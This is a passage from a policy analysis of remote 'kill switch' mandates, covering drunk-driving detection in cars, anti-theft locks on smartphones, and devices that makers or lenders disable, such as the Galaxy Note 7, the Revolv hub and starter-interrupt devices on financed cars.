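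| Accuracy for both groups | Sober trips stopped | Drunk trips stopped | Sober share of lock-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.27 billion | 126 million | 95% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127 million | 64% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 127 million | 15% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 127 million | 2% |

NHTSA's range of millions to tens of millions matches the bottom two rows better than the row for 99.9%. The agency may have been thinking of the early years, when few cars would have the technology. If one trip in 20 were in a car with a detector, 99.9% accuracy would mean about 11 million errors a year.

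These figures depend on an uncertain count of drunk trips. The count comes from 2020, when the pandemic disrupted travel, and people may not admit to all their drunk driving. If the true number were ten times higher, the sober share of lock-outs at 99.9% accuracy would fall from 64% to about 15%. The share would also vary by time and place. It would be under 1% outside a bar at closing time, where perhaps one driver in ten is drunk, but might be close to 100% on a weekday morning.

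Sober drivers would also not all face the same risk of a false positive. An alcohol sensor can distinguish someone who has drunk nothing from a drunk driver much more easily than it can someone just under the limit, so its false positives would probably cluster among people who had been drinking legally. A designer could reduce them by setting the car to react only well above 0.08, but this would let more drunk drivers through. False positives are a greater worry with camera systems, because a sober nurse driving home from a night shift might show the same signs as a drunk driver.

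If the car locked only after a driver failed two tests, a sober driver's risk of a lockout would drop from one in a thousand to one in a million, provided the tests' errors were independent. They often would not be, because a drunk passenger who set off the sensor during the first test would still be in the car for the second.

### Stranding, privacy and hacking

At 99.9% accuracy, a person who makes 1,000 trips a year would be falsely locked out about once a year. That would usually be a nuisance, but it could be dangerous for someone on a remote road in winter or trying to escape a violent partner. Fix (2026) argues against the mandate in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, citing NHTSA's own error figures and the danger of stranding sober drivers.

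Locking out a driver who is in fact drunk could still do harm. Someone who has been drinking at home when a wildfire approaches may be safer driving drunk than staying. An emergency override would let them leave, but drunk drivers with no emergency could use it too. The law's definition does not mention an override, so NHTSA would have to decide whether to allow one and how to discourage abuse.

Representative Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, makes a privacy argument instead. He told Breitbart News that the system "treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect", and he fears that drivers will become a source of data. His objection would apply even to a detector that never made a mistake, but it is stronger against cameras than against a breath sensor that produces a yes or no and discards the reading.

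Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), which campaigned for the law, replies in *HALT Drunk Driving Law* that the law "does not authorize collecting, storing, selling, or sharing driver data". MADD also says it rejects any technology that would give the government or police access. But not authorising these practices does not forbid them, and the definition Congress wrote has no rule on what a carmaker may do with the camera footage or whether an insurer or a court could later obtain it. NHTSA could settle some of this in the standard, and it lists privacy among the issues it must address before it can propose one.

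Cybersecurity is on the same list. A hacker could not remotely attack a detector with no outside connection. But MADD promotes the fact that carmakers could add impairment detection to existing cameras through an over-the-air software upgrade, which it compares to putting an app on a phone. Anyone able to send such an upgrade, or to impersonate the sender, might also be able to change the conditions under which the car starts. Lenders already disable borrowers' cars remotely with separate devices, so drivers have some reason to take this possibility seriously. Carmakers could address the risk by isolating the detector or tightly controlling its updates, but Congress has not required them to do either.

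### The case for the technology

In 2023, US crashes involving at least one driver with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or higher killed 12,429 people, about 30% of all traffic deaths. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, that impairment detectors in all new cars would save more than 10,000 lives a year.

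To reach that number, the technology would have to prevent about four in five of the 2023 deaths. This seems possible only with very reliable detectors in nearly every car on the road, which would take many years because people keep cars for a long time. The benefit would be much smaller in the first few years. Still, even a tenth of the estimated benefit would save 1,000 lives a year, and few available car-safety measures could match the full estimate.

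If the technology locked out sober drivers 227 million times and saved 10,000 lives, there would be about 23,000 false lock-outs for each life saved. If each one delayed a driver for a minute, the total delay per life saved would be about 16 days, which is well worth it. If each one delayed a driver for a whole day, the total would be about 62 years, close to a lifetime. What happens after a lock-out may therefore matter as much as the sensor's accuracy. Drivers would tolerate a mediocre detector if they could retest quickly, but they could come to hate even a very good one if a false lock-out meant a tow to the dealer.

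MADD also says that the technology "already exists today" and would be cheap. It estimates that the DADSS breath system would initially cost $150 to $200 a car, and that adding detection to an existing camera system would cost as little as a few dollars. Carmakers received the design for the breath sensor in 2025. Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring cameras, announced alcohol detection that September, and its competitor Smart Eye says two Japanese car models will have its version in 2028.

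NHTSA has the better argument about whether the technology is ready, though it would not necessarily dispute any of those announcements. A design package is a step towards a product, and a supplier's demonstration shows that a camera can identify some drunk drivers, but neither shows how often the system would stop sober people over billions of ordinary trips. No independent test has shown accuracy near 99.9%. MADD's examples do show that the technology is getting closer to ready, and that the industry may produce a usable system without waiting for the rule. Safety ratings can reward carmakers for trying the technology without forcing every buyer to have it. The insurers' institute plans to count such features towards its top safety award by 2030, and Europe's car-rating programme planned to start giving points for them in 2026.

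### Votes in Congress

Opponents have mostly tried to bar NHTSA from spending money to carry out Section 24220, which would leave the law itself in place. In November 2023 the House rejected such a ban by 201 votes to 229. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, tried again on 22 January 2026 and lost by a wider margin, 164 to 268, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Republicans held the majority both times, so a fair number of them did not support the ban.

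A ban fared better in the House Appropriations Committee, which voted 33 to 26 on 3 June 2026 to add it to its transport spending bill for the 2027 fiscal year. Cloud sponsored it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Washington Democrat (Moran 2026, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision to End Biden-Era Auto 'Kill Switch'*). MADD's chief executive, Stacey Stewart, called the vote "a victory for years of inaccurate claims" and said it would turn a requirement into the possibility of a study. The committee then approved the whole bill by 34 to 27 (Kilcarr 2026, *House Appropriations Approves FY 2027 THUD Bill*).

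NHTSA's February report may have helped the opponents win in June, after their January defeat, by giving them an official estimate of the errors. But the committee has only a fraction of the House's members, so its vote does not prove that opinion in the full House has changed.

Attempts at outright repeal have not succeeded. Representative Chip Roy of Texas filed a one-sentence repeal in April 2026, published in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (2026). In May, Eric Burlison of Missouri offered the same repeal as an amendment to BUILD America 250, a large transport bill, and then withdrew it, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *BUILD America 250 Act Markup Amendments*. Scott Perry of Pennsylvania sought a vote on his own version in that committee and lost 27 to 37. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of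 the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250* noted that a different committee had jurisdiction, which gave members a procedural reason to vote no, and that Perry intended to try again on the House floor.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has authority over car safety, has taken a milder approach. It approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act 48 to 1, according to Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions*. A draft of the bill from the week of the BUILD America 250 vote, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), lists no section repealing the mandate. The draft would require NHTSA to publish a plan every two years explaining why overdue rules are late and when to expect them.

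By early December 2026 neither the funding ban nor a repeal had become law. The Senate was still working on its transport spending bill in mid-November, when staff prepared the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Transportation, and Housing and Urban Development* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a stopgap from December, would extend temporary funding to 19 March 2027. It includes full-year funding only for Congress itself, military construction and veterans, so a final decision on the transport bill would have to wait. It would also extend existing surface-transport law again, which suggests that BUILD America 250 has not passed either. Temporary funding normally continues on the previous year's terms, and the House kept the ban out of that year's bill, so NHTSA can presumably keep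 working on the rule, which it had not proposed as of late October.

### What has held the rule up

The "kill switch" label has influenced the politics. The House Democratic Whip's summary of Massie's amendment uses the phrase, and Representative Andrew Clyde of Georgia supported the committee's ban by saying that the government should never have authority "to take control of Americans' cars", although Section 24220 gives it no such authority. Some members may have voted for the ban because they misunderstood the law, as MADD believes, but others could understand it and still dislike the surveillance or the error rate.

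The label explains much less about why there is no rule. None of the votes against the mandate has taken effect, so NHTSA has been free to work on it since 2021. The agency gave essentially the same technical reasons for the lack of a rule in December 2024, under the Biden administration, and in February 2026, under the Trump administration, so they were probably not an excuse invented for political convenience. It might still have moved cautiously to avoid a fight, and its reports do mention consumer acceptance.

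NHTSA is also often late with uncontroversial rules. In 2008 Congress ordered a rule on rear-view cameras by 2011, and the agency issued it in 2014. In 2012 Congress ordered a rule on warnings for unbuckled rear seat belts, due by 2015, and NHTSA issued it in January 2025. Both technologies were simple and already on sale. A two-year delay for a rule that depends on sensors not yet on sale is therefore unremarkable, and it would probably have happened even if nobody had called the technology a "kill switch".

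The missing technology is the main cause of the delay so far, though NHTSA is habitually slow and would likely have caused some delay even with a good sensor. The label could matter more once a detector works, because the best reason for postponing a decision would be gone. In 1974 Congress barred an interlock that had met every technical requirement NHTSA set for it. Smart Eye's alcohol detection is due to reach its first cars in 2028, the year after NHTSA's extension runs out.

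## Anti-theft locks on smartphones, a mandate that took effect

Apple introduced an anti-theft lock for smartphones in 2013, so legislators who wanted to mandate one had an easier job than NHTSA, which is still waiting for a sensor that works. Minnesota and California passed laws in 2014, and both mandates took effect in July 2015.

The laws were a response to street crime. More than half of all robberies in San Francisco in 2012 involved the theft of a mobile device, according to findings in California's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014). Legislators hoped thieves would stop stealing phones if nobody could use the stolen ones.

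### How an activation lock works

A thief usually wants to erase a phone and sell it to someone who will use it. A passcode may not prevent this, because a factory reset can remove it. An activation lock survives the reset. On an iPhone, it works like this:

1. The owner signs in to an Apple account and turns on Find My, the service that locates lost devices. This also turns on Activation Lock, and Apple's servers record which account the phone belongs to.
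2. If the phone disappears, the owner can mark it as lost from another device. The phone receives the command when it next has a connection, then locks itself and suspends card payments.
3. If a thief erases the phone, it has to contact Apple before anyone can set it up again. The server finds the link to the owner's account, and the phone asks for that account's password.
4. An owner who recovers the phone enters the password and can use it again.

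The third step works even if the owner never marks the phone as lost. Thieves often wrap a stolen phone in foil to block signals, which hides its location and delays the owner's command. But they have to unwrap it and connect it to the internet to set it up for a buyer.

Other companies were further behind. The wireless industry's *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*, which Minnesota required by January 2015, described their products. Samsung had a similar lock on most Galaxy S5 models, but customers had to turn it on. Owners of Microsoft's phones could lock or erase them remotely, but Microsoft was still working on a lock that would stay on after a reset.

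According to the industry report, an iPhone locks or erases itself remotely only at the user's command. But Apple runs the server, so it could presumably refuse to activate a phone even if the owner hadn't asked it to, as makers of other products have disabled devices after selling them.

### What Minnesota and California required

Minnesota acted first, in May 2014, after violent robberies at the state university. An earlier House bill would have required a "kill switch" that made lost or stolen phones inoperable (Eleff 2014, *Bill Summary*). Carriers that did not comply would have had to give customers theft insurance.

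The final law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740*, is much weaker. A new smartphone must have "preloaded antitheft functionality or be capable of downloading that functionality", at no cost to the buyer. The law does not define "antitheft", so a free app that only showed the phone on a map might have complied. It also has no rules on default settings, opting out, reversing a lock or government use, and its article on phone locks sets no penalty. MPR News' *Will the "kill switch" cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) quotes a journalist at The Verge who called the law toothless.

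Minnesota was stricter with used-phone dealers. They must record each seller's identification, film the seller's face and pay by mailed cheque or electronic transfer. Intentional violations are a misdemeanour. These rules make it harder to sell a stolen phone locally, whether or not it has a lock, but they do little about phones taken abroad.

California's law, SB 962, requires phones to include the lock when sold and to prompt the user to enable it during setup. The lock does not have to be switched on at sale, and the user can decline or disable it at any time. Once enabled, it must survive a factory reset, and the owner must be able to reverse it. The functions it has to block include calls, texts and internet use, but not calls to 911.

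A shop that knowingly sells a phone without the required lock faces a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone, and only public prosecutors can sue to collect it. The legislature also protected shops from liability if the lock fails or someone hacks it, unless the manufacturer had already told them that the flaw could not be fixed. This protection does not cover manufacturers, so it settled only part of the question of who pays when a mandated shut-off goes wrong.

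SB 962 does not forbid officials to use the lock, but a government agency's request to interrupt someone's phone service with it is subject to Section 7908 of the state's Public Utilities Code, which limits when officials can cut off communications.

### How the industry came round

On 15 April 2014, with Minnesota close to passing its law, the wireless trade group CTIA announced a voluntary commitment. Signatories included Apple, Google, Samsung, Microsoft and the largest American carriers. CTIA (2014) said that new models made after July 2015 would offer a free tool, preloaded or downloadable, to erase a missing phone and make it unusable until the owner unlocked it.

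The companies probably hoped to avoid mandates, and this worked with some politicians. Illinois state senator Toi Hutchinson responded, "We got the kill switch technology solution we wanted". Nine days after the announcement, SB 962 narrowly failed in the California Senate. Westside Today (2014) reported that opponents saw no need for a law.

The bill's sponsor, Mark Leno, then amended it to apply only to phones made and sold after July 2015, which matched the industry's own deadline. *California smartphone 'kill switch' bill advances* (Thompson, 2014) reports that the amendments ended Apple's and Microsoft's opposition. The Senate passed the bill on 8 May by 26 votes to 8, and the governor signed it in August. Apple already had most of what the law required, so it had little left to oppose.

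CTIA kept opposing the bill. The Consumer Federation of California quotes a spokesman for San Francisco's district attorney, who said that the makers of 97% of smartphones sold in the US had dropped their opposition. He suggested that the holdouts were protecting their profits from phone insurance. The federation's director, Richard Holober, estimated that carriers earned several billion dollars a year from phone theft insurance. That income gave carriers a motive to oppose the bill, but it doesn't prove that they acted on it, and they had already promised to allow the locks on their networks.

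CTIA's president, Steve Largent, also argued on security grounds that phones needed a variety of technologies so that hackers and criminals could not exploit a "trap door". This would have been a strong objection to a law that imposed one design, but SB 962 lets each manufacturer choose its own.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, opposed the bill for different reasons. EFF (2014) agreed that locks could help prevent theft but pointed out that customers could already choose from dozens of anti-theft tools. It feared that a mandate would favour whatever manufacturers installed and discourage better products from other companies. But a factory reset removes most ordinary apps, so outside developers would struggle to provide a lock that survives a reset without the manufacturer's help.

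Legislators had an answer to the argument that a mandate was unnecessary. A thief can't tell whether a particular phone has its lock enabled, so each locked phone makes stealing any phone a little less attractive. Because owners have no reason to consider this benefit to strangers when deciding whether to turn on a lock, too few may do so.

EFF also objected that SB 962 did not specify who could trigger the lock, and warned that police or hackers might use it. California had limited shutdowns of phone service after BART, the San Francisco area's rail operator, cut off wireless service during protests in 2011. EFF argued that those limits also legitimised a legal process for shutdowns, and that SB 962 would add the technical means. This concern was reasonable, because a later legislature could relax the legal limits while the locks stayed on people's phones.

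California's law also affected phones sold elsewhere. According to CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015), manufacturers indicated that most phones sold in the US would meet the law's standard, so they would not need a separate California model.

### Whether the locks reduced theft

Phone thefts in London suggest that locks deter thieves. Within months of Apple introducing its lock in 2013, iPhone thefts there fell 24% while Samsung thefts rose 3%, according to a report cited in IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide*. The report came from Secure Our Smartphones, an American initiative that campaigned for such locks.

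If iPhone thefts would otherwise have risen by 3%, as Samsung thefts did, the lock reduced them by about 26%. The effect on phone theft overall was probably smaller, because some thieves may have switched to Samsung phones. Changes in which phones people carried could also have affected the figures. Still, thefts of the two brands moved in opposite directions in the same city, which is better evidence that the lock worked than a general fall in crime would be.

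This is evidence that the lock reduced theft, but not that the mandates did. Apple introduced Activation Lock months before Minnesota passed its law and almost two years before either mandate took effect. The laws may have led other manufacturers to act sooner, since Samsung told Minnesota that it would add its lock to more models "for compliance with state laws". But the industry had also promised, under threat of legislation, to act by July 2015, the month the mandates took effect. Comparing thefts before and after that month therefore could not separate the effect of the laws from the effect of the promise.

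After the early fall, reported phone thefts in London rose from 64,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024, according to *Oral evidence* (2025) from a hearing of the British Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. About 80% of the stolen phones were Apple devices. Most owners were using the lock. Apple told the same committee in its *Written Evidence* (2025) that more than 90% of its UK users had Find My enabled.

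Apple (2025) says that the lock "dramatically reduces the commercial value" of a stolen iPhone. But Darren Scates of London's Metropolitan Police told the MPs that stolen phones still sold for £300 to £400 on the street, compared with perhaps £1,000 to £1,300 new. Thieves can also sell the parts, which Apple says are sometimes worth more together than the phone. In October 2024 Apple extended Activation Lock to some parts. A phone repaired with one of these parts from a locked device shows a warning and may lose some features. Thieves also send victims fake or threatening messages to get their account details, which let them get past the lock without hacking the phone.

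Many stolen phones seem to find new users abroad. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* analysed 4,177 stolen iPhones. Activation Lock was on in 70% of them, yet 84% later connected to Apple's network, so at least 54% had the lock on and still connected. Thieves may not have bypassed the lock on all of those phones, since a locked phone presumably contacts Apple even when an attempt to activate it fails. The police were still working with Apple to understand the data.

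### What British police and MPs have asked for

British networks already block phones reported stolen, using the IMEI, a number that identifies the phone's modem. But Scates said the industry body that coordinates blocking covers only about 10% of the world's operators, with poor coverage in Africa and the Far East. About three-quarters of phones stolen in London go abroad. Police therefore want Apple and Google to stop reported phones from connecting to their cloud services anywhere in the world.

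Apple's representative, Gary Davis, told MPs that the company worried about fraud by "a person who claims to be the owner", according to the BBC's *Apple and Google clash with police and MPs over phone thefts*. Someone could sell a phone, report it stolen and leave the buyer with a useless device. Activation Lock avoids this problem by asking for a password, but a block based on theft reports would require someone to judge whether each report was true. Apple said it was considering how IMEI blocking might work.

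In March 2026, Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, gave the industry until June to make stolen phones unusable worldwide and said he would otherwise ask the government to legislate, according to the force's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*. Hanson (2026), in *Mobile Phones*, told Parliament that the Home Office preferred to give the talks more time but would consider acting if they failed.

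In June, the police and Apple agreed to share information about stolen phones, and Apple strengthened its security worldwide. Rowley said that "the vast majority of phones" stolen in recent weeks had not been factory reset, TechRadar reported. He still wanted a law requiring phone companies to publish data on stolen devices that reconnect. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, the force also asked the Home Office to start preparing minimum technical standards in case the industry failed to deliver. In October, the force was still urging the government to consider legislation.

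London recorded 39,793 phone thefts and robberies from January to August 2026, down 19% from the same months of 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). It is hard to credit Apple with much of this decline, because offences had already fallen 12% in 2025 and police had made hundreds of arrests. The force put the fall for January to May 2026 at 20.6%. If both figures count the same offences, the drop from June to August was about 16%, so the decline had not sped up by the end of the summer, though criminals may need longer to learn that stolen iPhones are worth less.

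### Why companies and owners accepted the mandate

Two features of phone locks probably made the American mandates easier to accept, though this is an inference from one case. The lock already worked on millions of iPhones, so legislators knew it could be built. It also benefited the person who bought the phone, by making their data safer and perhaps lowering their risk of robbery. Buyers of AI chips may see no such benefit in a lock that serves someone else's export policy.

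Mistakes also did fairly little harm. An owner who locked a phone by accident could unlock it with a password, while a sober driver stranded by a faulty sensor might have no similar fix. An honest buyer of a used phone can still end up with one that only its previous owner can unlock, so Apple advises buyers to check for a lock before paying.

Leaving control with the phone's owner can't have been enough by itself for the mandate to take effect, since smart guns also leave control with their owners and New Jersey's mandate still failed. But New Jersey's law threatened dealers' sales of ordinary guns, while California required little more of phone manufacturers than they had just promised.

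Control seems to have mattered to Apple, though. The company dropped its opposition to SB 962 within weeks of the failed vote, once Leno amended the bill. It was much more reluctant about the British proposal, under which someone without the owner's password could get a phone disabled by reporting it.

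## Devices disabled by their makers and lenders

In December 2016 Samsung set out to use an ordinary software update to stop some of its customers' phones from charging. Nobody had reported those phones stolen, and no law required Samsung to be able to disable them. Car lenders get a similar power to disable borrowers' cars through the contracts the borrowers sign.

### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 in October 2016 because the phone could overheat. By December, American owners had returned more than 93% of the recalled phones. To bring in the rest, Samsung announced an update that would stop them from charging and from working as mobile devices. It planned to start the rollout on 19 December and finish within 30 days. Owners who returned the phone could get a refund or an exchange.

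In Canada, Samsung's update cut the Galaxy Note7 off from mobile networks, according to Neowin's *Verizon won't release update to break Galaxy Note7 devices in the US*. The American version addressed the hazardous battery more directly.

Verizon, the largest American carrier, refused to send the update, citing the "added risk" to owners who had no other phone to switch to (Fortune, 2016). In a statement quoted by Android Authority, it said it would not disable phones "in the heart of the holiday travel season", when owners might need to reach family or the emergency services.

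Both companies made safety arguments. Samsung could point out that a battery fire might hurt people who had no say in whether the owner kept the phone, and that the owner had already had about two months to return it. But an owner whose only phone stopped working on a winter road could also be in danger. California's phone-lock law addresses this risk by keeping 911 calls available on locked phones. That would not have helped a Note 7 owner for long, because the phone could no longer charge and its battery would soon run out.

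Verizon's objection was about timing. On 16 December, Verizon (2016) said that it would send the update on 5 January, after the holidays. MacRumors (2016) gave dates of 27 December for T-Mobile, 5 January for AT&T and 8 January for Sprint, so none of the four carriers planned to meet Samsung's original date. Samsung relied on the carriers to send the update to their customers, so each carrier could delay it.

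Verizon's delay in sending the Note 7 update gave travellers time to replace their phones but left some faulty batteries in use for up to three weeks longer. No court or regulator appears to have held anyone liable for the update, but Verizon might have had to explain the delay if a phone had caught fire during that time.

### Revolv's home hub

Earlier that year, the smart-thermostat maker Nest Labs decided to shut down the Revolv hub without any such safety reason. The hub, which Revolv had sold since 2013 for $299, let people control lights, locks and thermostats from different brands through one app. Nest bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub, but kept its cloud service running. In February 2016, Nest told owners that their hub and app "will no longer work" from 15 May.

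The hubs needed Nest's servers, so they stopped working when Nest turned off the service. Nest did not have to send a command to each hub. An operating licence could stop an AI chip in much the same way.

Revolv had sold the hub with a "lifetime subscription", according to Perzanowski in *FTC's Revolv investigation*. Nest at first promised only to consider complaints case by case, and Pressman (2016) described a growing backlash in *Nest’s Meager Response To Revolv Users Falls Short*. Within a couple of weeks, Nest was offering full refunds. Perzanowski guesses that an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had a lot to do with the refunds.

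American consumer law treats a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In a July letter to Nest, FTC (2016) staff said they had been concerned that the shutdown would cause this kind of injury, since reasonable buyers would not expect the seller to make their hub unusable. They cited a case in which a pest-control company promised customers a fixed annual fee for life and then raised it.

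The staff closed the inquiry without recommending action, because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was refunding the full price. They added that closing it did not mean no violation had occurred. The owners therefore had a strong objection, but no court ruled on it. The case is also a weak guide to what would happen with a popular product, because full refunds would cost far more. Rich, an FTC official, wrote in *What happens when the sun sets on a smart product?* that the case raised broader issues about products that stop working because the seller decides they should.

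### Sonos's recycle mode

Sonos, which makes wireless speakers, let customers decide whether to disable their devices. In October 2019 it began offering owners of certain old models 30% off a new one if they put the old device into "recycle mode", according to The Next Web's *Sonos abandons ‘Recycle Mode’ on old speakers after much backlash* (2020). This started an irreversible 21-day countdown, after which the device would permanently stop working. What Hi-Fi?'s *Sonos kills off its controversial and device-bricking 'Recycle Mode'* lists the eligible products, which included the original Play:5 speaker and some amplifiers made as late as 2015.

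Pocket-lint's *Sonos will no longer use Recycle Mode to brick your older devices* reports that Sonos said the mode made sure the owner's data was deleted and that anyone could refuse the discount. The second point is a good answer to the complaint from Revolv's customers, since nobody lost a speaker without agreeing to it. But critics were mainly worried about waste. Consumer NZ's *Tech obsolescence and what you can do about it* (2020) objected that Sonos was giving people a reason to throw away speakers they could have reused or sold.

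Sonos removed recycle mode from its app in late February 2020 and kept the discount. Customers could instead call the company and do a factory reset, which erased their data but left the speaker working, according to ITPro's *Sonos backpedals on bricking its traded-in tech*. So Sonos had never needed to disable the speakers to protect customers' data. Bad publicity seems to have been enough to change its policy, without any finding of liability. Sonos still planned to stop updating its older models that May.

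### Cars that lenders can switch off

Starter-interrupt devices have done much more harm than the other three shut-offs. By 2014 about 2 million vehicles had them, and lenders used them in roughly a quarter of American subprime car loans (loans to people with poor credit), according to the Bend Bulletin's *Miss a payment?* (2014), a reprint of a New York Times report. Lenders make the device a condition of the loan (Atta-Krah, Iowa Law Review, 2023). A device with GPS also shows the lender where to find the car.

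A lender can block a car's ignition from a computer or phone. Lionel Vead, who ran collections at a Louisiana credit union, said he had once disabled a car while shopping at Walmart. He also said he usually waited until a borrower was at least 30 days behind on payments, disabled the car only when it was at the borrower's home or workplace, and turned it back on in an emergency.

Other lenders acted sooner after a missed payment. Mary Bolender of Las Vegas was three days behind when her van would not start. She needed to take her ten-year-old daughter, who had asthma and a fever of 103.5°F, to an emergency room, but the lender wanted more than $389 before it would let the van start. Verizon later worried about this kind of emergency, and the lender's only reason for disabling the van was a late payment.

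Accounts conflict on whether the devices can stop a moving car. Atta-Krah describes a lender shutting off a woman's car while she was driving her asthmatic daughter to the emergency room. This is apparently Bolender's case, but in the newspaper's account the van never started. Another Las Vegas borrower, T. Candice Smith, testified that her car shut down on a highway. Her lender said this was impossible, and the device's maker, PassTime, said its products only prevent a car from starting. Smith and the lender settled confidentially, so the public never learned who was right.

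Lenders argue that the devices let them offer loans to people they would otherwise turn down. This is plausible, because a lender that loses less money can accept riskier borrowers. PassTime said its technology had cut late payments from nearly 29% to about 7%, but it sells the product, and some borrowers may have paid on time by falling behind on rent or other bills. The industry also argues that a borrower can restart a disabled car as soon as they pay, which is quicker and cheaper than recovering it from an impound lot.

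Borrowers' lawyers call remotely disabling a car "electronic repossession". State laws typically don't let a lender seize a car until the borrower is in default, which often means at least 30 days of missed payments. Bolender's lender disabled her van four times in 2014, and she was not in default any of those times. Tracking borrowers' cars can also be dangerous. After a woman fled from her abusive husband to a shelter, a Texas lender located and repossessed her car because she had driven outside the four counties her contract allowed.

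By 2018 about half a dozen states had rules on devices that let lenders shut off a borrower's car remotely, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late Payment?* (2018). All required lenders to tell borrowers about the device. Most also required 24 or 48 hours' warning before a shut-off, and many provided for grace periods or emergency overrides. Colorado barred lenders from stopping a car when doing so would endanger the people in it. Nevada passed a law that treats a shut-off as a repossession, after bills failed there in 2013 and 2015.

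### Thousands of wrongful shut-offs

Those rules work only if the lender knows who has paid. USASF Servicing, which managed loans for a chain of used-car dealers in the Southeast, often didn't know. Its policy was to make a car beep for four days after a missed payment and disable it on the fifth, unless the borrower had promised to pay.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, sued USASF in August 2023. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2023), USASF had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times since 2016 and wrongly set off more than 71,000 warnings. At least 5,200 of the wrongful shut-offs hit borrowers who were not in default or had promised to pay. At least 1,500 more came after USASF explicitly promised not to disable the car. The company admitted the errors and attributed them to programming mistakes, systems that failed to communicate, and human error.

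Nobody can calculate an error rate, because the number of correct shut-offs is unknown. The devices apparently worked as designed, and the mistakes were in the records and instructions used to control them. In 2008 Schneier warned that remote control of many kinds of device would need "a nearly flawless hierarchical system of authority", though he thought closed systems would be easier to get right. USASF still made thousands of errors with a fairly simple system, in which one company decided which cars to disable.

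USASF filed for bankruptcy three weeks after the CFPB sued it, and it never answered the complaint. The judge therefore treated the CFPB's factual allegations as admitted and found the company liable. She wrote in the *Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2024) that any "minute benefit" from cheaper financing would be far smaller than the harm from unpredictable and unlawful collection. She applied the same three-part unfairness test that the FTC staff had considered with Revolv. But the ruling covers only wrongful activations, so it doesn't settle whether a lender may disable the car of someone who really is five days late.

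The judge at first rejected the CFPB's estimate of $500 in harm for each wrongful shut-off because the agency's own lawyers had supplied it. After an expert on car loans supported the figure, she accepted it, along with $100 for each day of wrongful beeping. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2024) put the damage at about $3.8 million for the shut-offs and $21.3 million for the beeping. The full judgment, including other violations and a $10 million penalty, was about $42.6 million.

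The judgment was against only the loan servicer, USASF, not the company that made the devices. USASF had already closed, so borrowers may receive only a fraction of what the court awarded them.

### Disclosure and repair rules

Lawmakers have responded to abandoned products mainly by trying to give buyers more information. In 2024 FTC staff looked up 184 connected products and found that nearly 89% of the manufacturers' web pages did not say how long the software would be supported (FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Software Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024); Consumer Reports' *The Hidden Lifespan of Smart Devices*). Even with basic internet searches, staff could not find this information for 124 of the products. The FTC said that failing to disclose it could violate existing warranty law, and that a company could also break the law by implying that a product would last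 longer than its support.

Consumer Reports' *Model Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025) gave states a template for requiring manufacturers to disclose how long they will support their products. A California bill would require manufacturers to promise at least five years of support and to notify customers as it runs out (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 898*, 2026). The bill had passed the state Senate by 27 May 2026 (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB898*, 2026). New York legislators amended a similar bill on 18 May, shortly before a possible Assembly vote (FastDemocracy, *A 10132*, 2026).

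Such a law would have helped Revolv's customers decide whether to spend $299, but a company could still disable a product once the promised period ended. Security can even be a reason to shut off old devices, since hackers may exploit those that no longer receive updates.

State repair laws have a similar gap. A Texas law adopted in 2025 requires manufacturers to offer parts, tools and documentation on fair terms. These would help an owner fix a broken speaker but not a hub that needs a server the company has turned off.

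European law goes further. The European Union's 2024 directive on repair, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, covers products such as phones and washing machines. It bars manufacturers from using contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct repairs without a legitimate reason. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, generally requires at least five years of security support for connected products, or less if people are likely to use the product for a shorter time. Its main requirements are due to take effect in December 2027. Neither law requires companies to keep cloud services running indefinitely.

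### Laws against kill switches

Montana and Florida passed laws in 2025 that restrict remote disabling directly. Under the Montana Legislature's *An Act Establishing Kill Switch Laws* (2025), in force since 1 October 2025, a company needs a warrant or other court order to activate a kill switch on someone's personal property. The definition of a kill switch covers remote mechanisms that work regardless of the owner's consent, including those that drain a battery faster or shorten the life of the software. An individual can claim $10,000 per violation without proving financial loss. A company that owns a data centre cannot claim this, because the act defines an individual as a natural person.

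The act exempts devices that lenders use to enforce loans. *Team effort protects Montana dealers on bill concerning starter interrupt devices* (2025), from the used-car dealers' trade group NIADA, explains how this happened. NIADA and PassTime told the bill's sponsor that without the devices, fewer people with poor credit would get car loans, and he agreed to an exception. They also argued that a borrower does not fully own a financed car. That is a reason to let lenders recover cars from people who don't pay, but it doesn't address the problem of borrowers who have paid and still can't start the engine.

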